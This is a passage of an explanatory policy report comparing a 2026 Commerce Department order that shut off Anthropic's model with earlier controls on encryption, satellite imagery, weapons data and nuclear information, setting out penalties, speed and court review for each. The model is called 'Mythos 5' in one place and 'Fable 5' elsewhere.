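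Federal prosecutors in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for three years. Arthur, who covered the case for The Independent, reported a maximum jail term of 51 months. The prosecutors closed the investigation in January 1996 without bringing charges or giving a reason. Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), published their letter closing the case in a news release. One of the prosecutors, William Keane, warned people not to conclude that "the Internet is now free for export", according to press quotes that McCullagh (1996) forwarded to a mailing list.

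The case against Zimmermann would have been hard to win. In the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*, Simson Garfinkel, who wrote a book about PGP, said that Zimmermann had never exported the program and that the government had never clearly ruled on whether putting software online counted as exporting it. Critics pointed out that anyone could lawfully mail the same code abroad on paper. A conviction might have frightened other programmers, but it would not have recovered the copies of PGP already in circulation.

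In June 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission before publishing his encryption program, Snuffle, and sent it the source code with papers explaining it. Officials told him he needed a license to publish, and he sued. After a trial judge ruled that his code was protected speech, President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to Commerce, so Bernstein had to add Commerce to his lawsuit. He won again in August 1997, but the judge suspended her injunction two weeks later while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

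The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, almost seven years after he first wrote to the State Department. It held that the export rules worked as a system of licensing before publication, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The opinion therefore does not bind later courts.

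The rehearing never took place, because the government changed the rules. From January 2000, companies could sell mass-market encryption to most of the world after a single technical review, and programmers could post their source code online if they notified Commerce. The government loosened the rules partly because of Bernstein's victories, but also because American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors and anyone who wanted strong encryption could already get it.

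Bernstein got into court by claiming a constitutional violation, which was almost the only way to challenge an export licensing decision, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999). A lab fighting an order on a hosted model could cite the court's criticism of unlimited discretion. But it would have more trouble presenting itself as a scientist who wants to publish, because it keeps its code secret and sells the results.

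### Satellite imagery: an off switch in the license

A company that wants to operate a private imaging satellite needs a license from the Commerce Department, through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The government can still intervene after granting the license. An older version of the rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), allowed it to limit the collection of certain images, or their distribution to itself and "approved recipients". Lutnick used a similar arrangement when he restored access to Mythos 5 for the organizations on his list.

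The current federal rules, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), sort satellites into three tiers by comparing their images with those already on the market. A satellite faces the fewest conditions if foreign companies outside the licensing system already sell equivalent images. Operators in the two higher tiers must be able to limit imaging temporarily when the Commerce Department tells them to, a power often called shutter control. NOAA (2020) wrote that it wanted the United States to remain the "flag of choice" for satellite operators, and an American company gains little from a license that bars it from selling what its competitors sell.

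Satellite licensing officials have to compare a system with its competitors. Under a similar rule, Commerce would have had to consider Anthropic's argument that weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. The export rules Commerce used allowed it to ignore that argument.

The agencies also have to consult each other. The *Memorandum of Understanding Among the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, and Interior* (2017), now an appendix to the rules, sets out how those departments and the Director of National Intelligence agreed to handle licensing and operations together. Kessler told Congress that the June order, by contrast, had no interagency review.

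The fines are small. Congress capped them at $10,000 per day of violation, so an operator that ignored a restriction for 18 days could owe $180,000, before inflation adjustments. Commerce can also ask a federal judge to stop the satellite's operations at once, and an operator that loses its license can't stay in business. The operator is entitled to a hearing and then to ordinary court review, which ECRA mostly denies to exporters.

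When American forces began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to images of the country from Space Imaging instead of the government using shutter control. The company's Ikonos satellite took the sharpest commercial images then on sale. The agency paid about $1.9 million a month for the arrangement, which critics called "checkbook shutter control", and let it lapse after two months. The military got pictures it could use, and news organizations had no government order to challenge in court.

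Buying exclusive use of a frontier model would cost far more than the Ikonos deal. Anthropic was taking in about $3.9 billion a month in early June. If a leading model brought in a tenth of that, replacing the revenue would cost the government about 200 times the deal's monthly price. The seller would also have to agree, and a lab with millions of customers would worry about losing them for good.

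### Weapons data: fines, monitors and years of delay

Under the Arms Export Control Act, a company needs a State Department license before it gives a foreign person a blueprint, repair manual or other technical data about military equipment. This applies to foreign employees inside the United States too. The rules also cover defense services, such as training foreign engineers. The department publishes a list of the controlled equipment.

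The maximum civil fine for each violation is the greater of about $1.27 million (the $1.2 million Peters cited to Congress, adjusted for inflation) and twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation can bring a criminal fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. The State Department can also debar a company, which ends its lawful trade in military exports.

Most cases end in a consent agreement, a settlement in which the company pays a fine and accepts supervision. In August 2026 the American subsidiary of BAE Systems, a British arms maker, agreed to a $36 million settlement. Global Sanctions' *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (2026) reports that the subsidiary sent technical data without permission to Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany, among other countries, and provided unlicensed defense services in France, Italy and Indonesia. It will pay $18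 million and spend the other $18 million on compliance.

The agreement lasts three years. BAE has six months to improve its procedures and training, and must install an automated system for tracking exports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$36 million penalty for export violations* reports that an outside compliance officer will oversee the company's work for at least 24 months, and that BAE itself had disclosed all but one of the violations. State cited those disclosures when it decided not to debar the company.

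Large arms makers can usually expect such leniency. When BAE settled a different case for $79 million in 2011, the State Department decided to debar the company and simultaneously rescinded the debarment, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explained. BIS is similarly lenient with large exporters when it suspends denial orders.

The fines are also well below the maximum. GE Aerospace agreed in April to pay $36 million for 116 violations (Lexology's *GE Aerospace to pay $36m for alleged US export breaches*, 2026), an average of about $310,000 each. RTX, another defense company, agreed to pay $200 million, half of it suspended, for 750 violations (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$200 million penalty for hundreds of export violations*), an average of about $267,000 each. Both averages are between a fifth and a quarter of the flat maximum.

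These cases move slowly. Boeing started reporting a series of violations in December 2017 and settled them for $51 million in early 2024, according to Clifford Chance's *Sky High Penalty* (2024). In some of the violations, foreign employees and contractors, including people in China, received data they were not allowed to see.

Boeing's case is a good guide to how the government might treat a lab that let foreign staff handle restricted weights, because a company can work out afterwards who opened which file. An outside compliance officer could also check access to the weights without understanding the model. The case is a poor guide to enforcing an emergency order, because a penalty imposed six years after a dangerous model goes online would come after its developer had replaced the model many times.

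Anthropic's June 30 promises resemble a consent agreement in that the company accepted continuing obligations in exchange for relief. Unlike BAE's agreement, which lists the violations and expires after three years, Anthropic's promises have no known end date, and Lutnick never charged the company with a violation.

### Nuclear secrets and *The Progressive*

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment somebody thinks of it until the government declassifies it. This applies even if that person has never seen a government document. Anyone who discloses it with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for 10 years, or for life if they intended that result. The Code of Federal Regulations also allows fines of up to $187,668 per security violation for companies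 that handle such data under Energy Department contracts.

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Energy Department a draft article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and said he had used only public information. Officials said the draft contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine replied on March 7 that it would publish unless the government quickly got a restraining order. The government got the order two days later, 10 days after receiving the draft.

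In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin replaced a temporary order blocking a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb with a longer injunction on March 26. He accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren saw a vital difference between the cases because Congress had passed a statute against disclosing the kind of information in the article. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage free speech, but wrongly refusing the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

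The magazine obeyed, and in June it asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public. The government had accidentally declassified two reports on weapon design and left them on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three key concepts in Morland's article. Warren, of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, still refused. He held that a clerical error does not put a secret in the public domain, though he admitted he could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports.

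On September 16 another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who had worked out much of the design as a hobby. The Justice Department dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* had spent $150,000 on lawyers by then, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The appeals court vacated the injunction, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Morland's article appeared in November, and the government prosecuted nobody.

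The injunction kept the magazine from publishing the article for six months but did not restrain Hansen, who was not a party to the case. The lawsuit may even have made the secret harder to keep. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that officials, by fighting so hard over the article, had confirmed that Morland's design was substantially right. An order that names one model for its hacking ability carries a similar risk, because foreign intelligence services would learn from it which model is worth stealing.

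### Part 810: approval for nuclear help

The Energy Department also controls unclassified nuclear technology and assistance, under rules called Part 810. Some activities and destinations have general approval, and an American who wants to help with anything else needs specific approval from the Secretary of Energy. Because the rules cover assistance, an engineer can break them by giving advice. The government does not have to prove that a file or a machine left the country, though it might have to prove this to punish an AI lab for answering a prompt.

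Allen Ho, an American engineer, went to prison under this law. Prosecutors charged him alongside China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company, and he pleaded guilty to conspiring to help produce nuclear material abroad without approval. In August 2017 a judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison and a $20,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2017). King's College London noted that the government had relied on a part of the rules it had never used before, which suggests that a lack of precedent may not protect an executive from prosecution.

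Since 2023 the Department of Energy has also had a procedure for civil fines. The department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2023) set the maximum at $112,131 per violation, rising with inflation. The department does not have to show intent, and it wrote that a negligent violation can damage national security as much as a willful one. If the company asks for a hearing, the department must prove the violation there.

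The department also explained how it would count violations, which BIS has never done for an online service. Someone who emails controlled information abroad commits one violation, however long the recipient keeps it. A company that lets a foreign national into a facility that holds controlled information for five days in a row commits a continuing violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

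If BIS counted violations by the day, a lab that kept a restricted model available abroad for 30 days would face a maximum penalty of about $11.2 million at the current flat rate. That is far below the $37.4 billion maximum if each of 100,000 accounts counted as a violation. But the Energy Department's example involved only one foreign visitor. If each user's access were a separate continuing violation, counting by the day would raise the total above $37.4 billion.

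### The June order beside the older regimes

| Regime | License before or order after | Published criteria | Speed | Maximum penalty | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, early 1990s | License before export | A public list, but wide discretion over licenses | Three years to close the Zimmermann case; almost seven before the appeal ruling for Bernstein | $1 million and 10 years in prison per violation | In practice, constitutional claims only |
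| Satellite imagery | Both | Yes for licenses; broad grounds for later restrictions | Up to 120 days for a license; a restriction can apply at once | $10,000 a day before inflation; loss of the license | Yes, after an agency hearing |
| Weapons data | License before export | Yes | Over six years from Boeing's first disclosure to its settlement | About $1.27 million or twice the transaction per violation; 20 years in prison | Courts cannot review what is on the list |
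| Restricted nuclear data | A standing ban, which a court can enforce before publication | A broad definition in the statute | 10 days from draft to restraining order | 10 years in prison, or life with intent to injure | Yes; a judge has to grant the injunction |
| Part 810 nuclear assistance | Approval before the activity | Yes | 16 months from Ho's indictment to his sentence | About $112,000 per violation per day in 2023; 10 years in prison, or life with intent to injure | Yes, after an agency hearing |
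| Order to Anthropic, 2026 | Order three days after release, creating a license requirement | None | Under five hours from letter to shutdown | $374,474 or twice the transaction per violation; 20 years in prison | Mostly excluded, except in penalty cases |

The June order formally resembles the controls on weapons data, since Lutnick required a license for exports and the penalties are of the same kind. But the State Department mostly punishes companies for transfers they made years ago, while Lutnick wanted to stop ongoing activity.

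The order most resembles a restriction on satellite imaging. Space Imaging and Anthropic each ran a system that customers used but never possessed, so each could cut customers off at any time. In both cases the government can restore access for approved customers first and lift the restriction when its concern passes. *The Progressive* is a weaker comparison because the magazine would have lost control of Morland's article as soon as it published, whereas Anthropic could still switch off Fable 5 three days after launch.

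A satellite operator, however, accepts when it takes the license that it may be restricted, so it can design its equipment to comply and warn its customers in advance. Anthropic had made no such preparations because it didn't need a license to release Fable 5. The restriction on Anthropic was also broader in effect. An operator told to stop photographing Afghanistan could still sell pictures of other places, while Anthropic had to cut off users in the United States as well.

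Commercial satellite images also had relatively few buyers in 2001, and most of them could wait. A frontier model serves millions of people in real time, and companies build it into their own products, so a sudden order can interrupt a hospital or law firm in the middle of a task. The lab cannot make the sales it lost during a shutdown later, whereas Space Imaging could sell its Afghan images once the exclusive deal ended.

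The June order is also the only case in the table that had no published criteria, took effect within hours and was largely closed to court review. The government moved nearly as fast against *The Progressive*, but it had to persuade a judge first. Commerce can also act quickly against a satellite operator, but under conditions the operator has already accepted, and the operator can go to court afterwards. If Congress wants a power to shut off models quickly, the satellite rules show that it can still keep published criteria and court review.

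### After the weights are out

The comparison with satellites fails once a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them. Ikonos was a single satellite that its owner controlled, and customers who bought its pictures could not use them to take new ones. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer, so an order to switch off the developer's service would affect only the customers who still used it.

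PGP is the better comparison for that case, though not an exact one. Anyone with a home computer could run PGP, but the largest models need expensive servers, so the government could still try to restrict chips or the companies that rent them out. That would hinder a hobbyist or a small criminal group much more than a foreign intelligence service with its own data center.

Hansen reached ideas similar to Morland's without seeing his article, and the injunction against *The Progressive* became pointless when a newspaper printed them. Similarly, even if Fable 5 stays on Anthropic's servers, another developer could build a model with the same abilities without copying its weights, and an order to Anthropic would not bind that developer.

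When told that other countries would build the bomb eventually, Warren wrote that "time itself may be very important", and he was willing to restrain a magazine to delay them. The same reasoning could justify switching off a hosted model for a few weeks while banks and hospitals repair the flaws it can find. It is much weaker for an open-ended order, because the restriction continues to burden customers just as much while competitors catch up.
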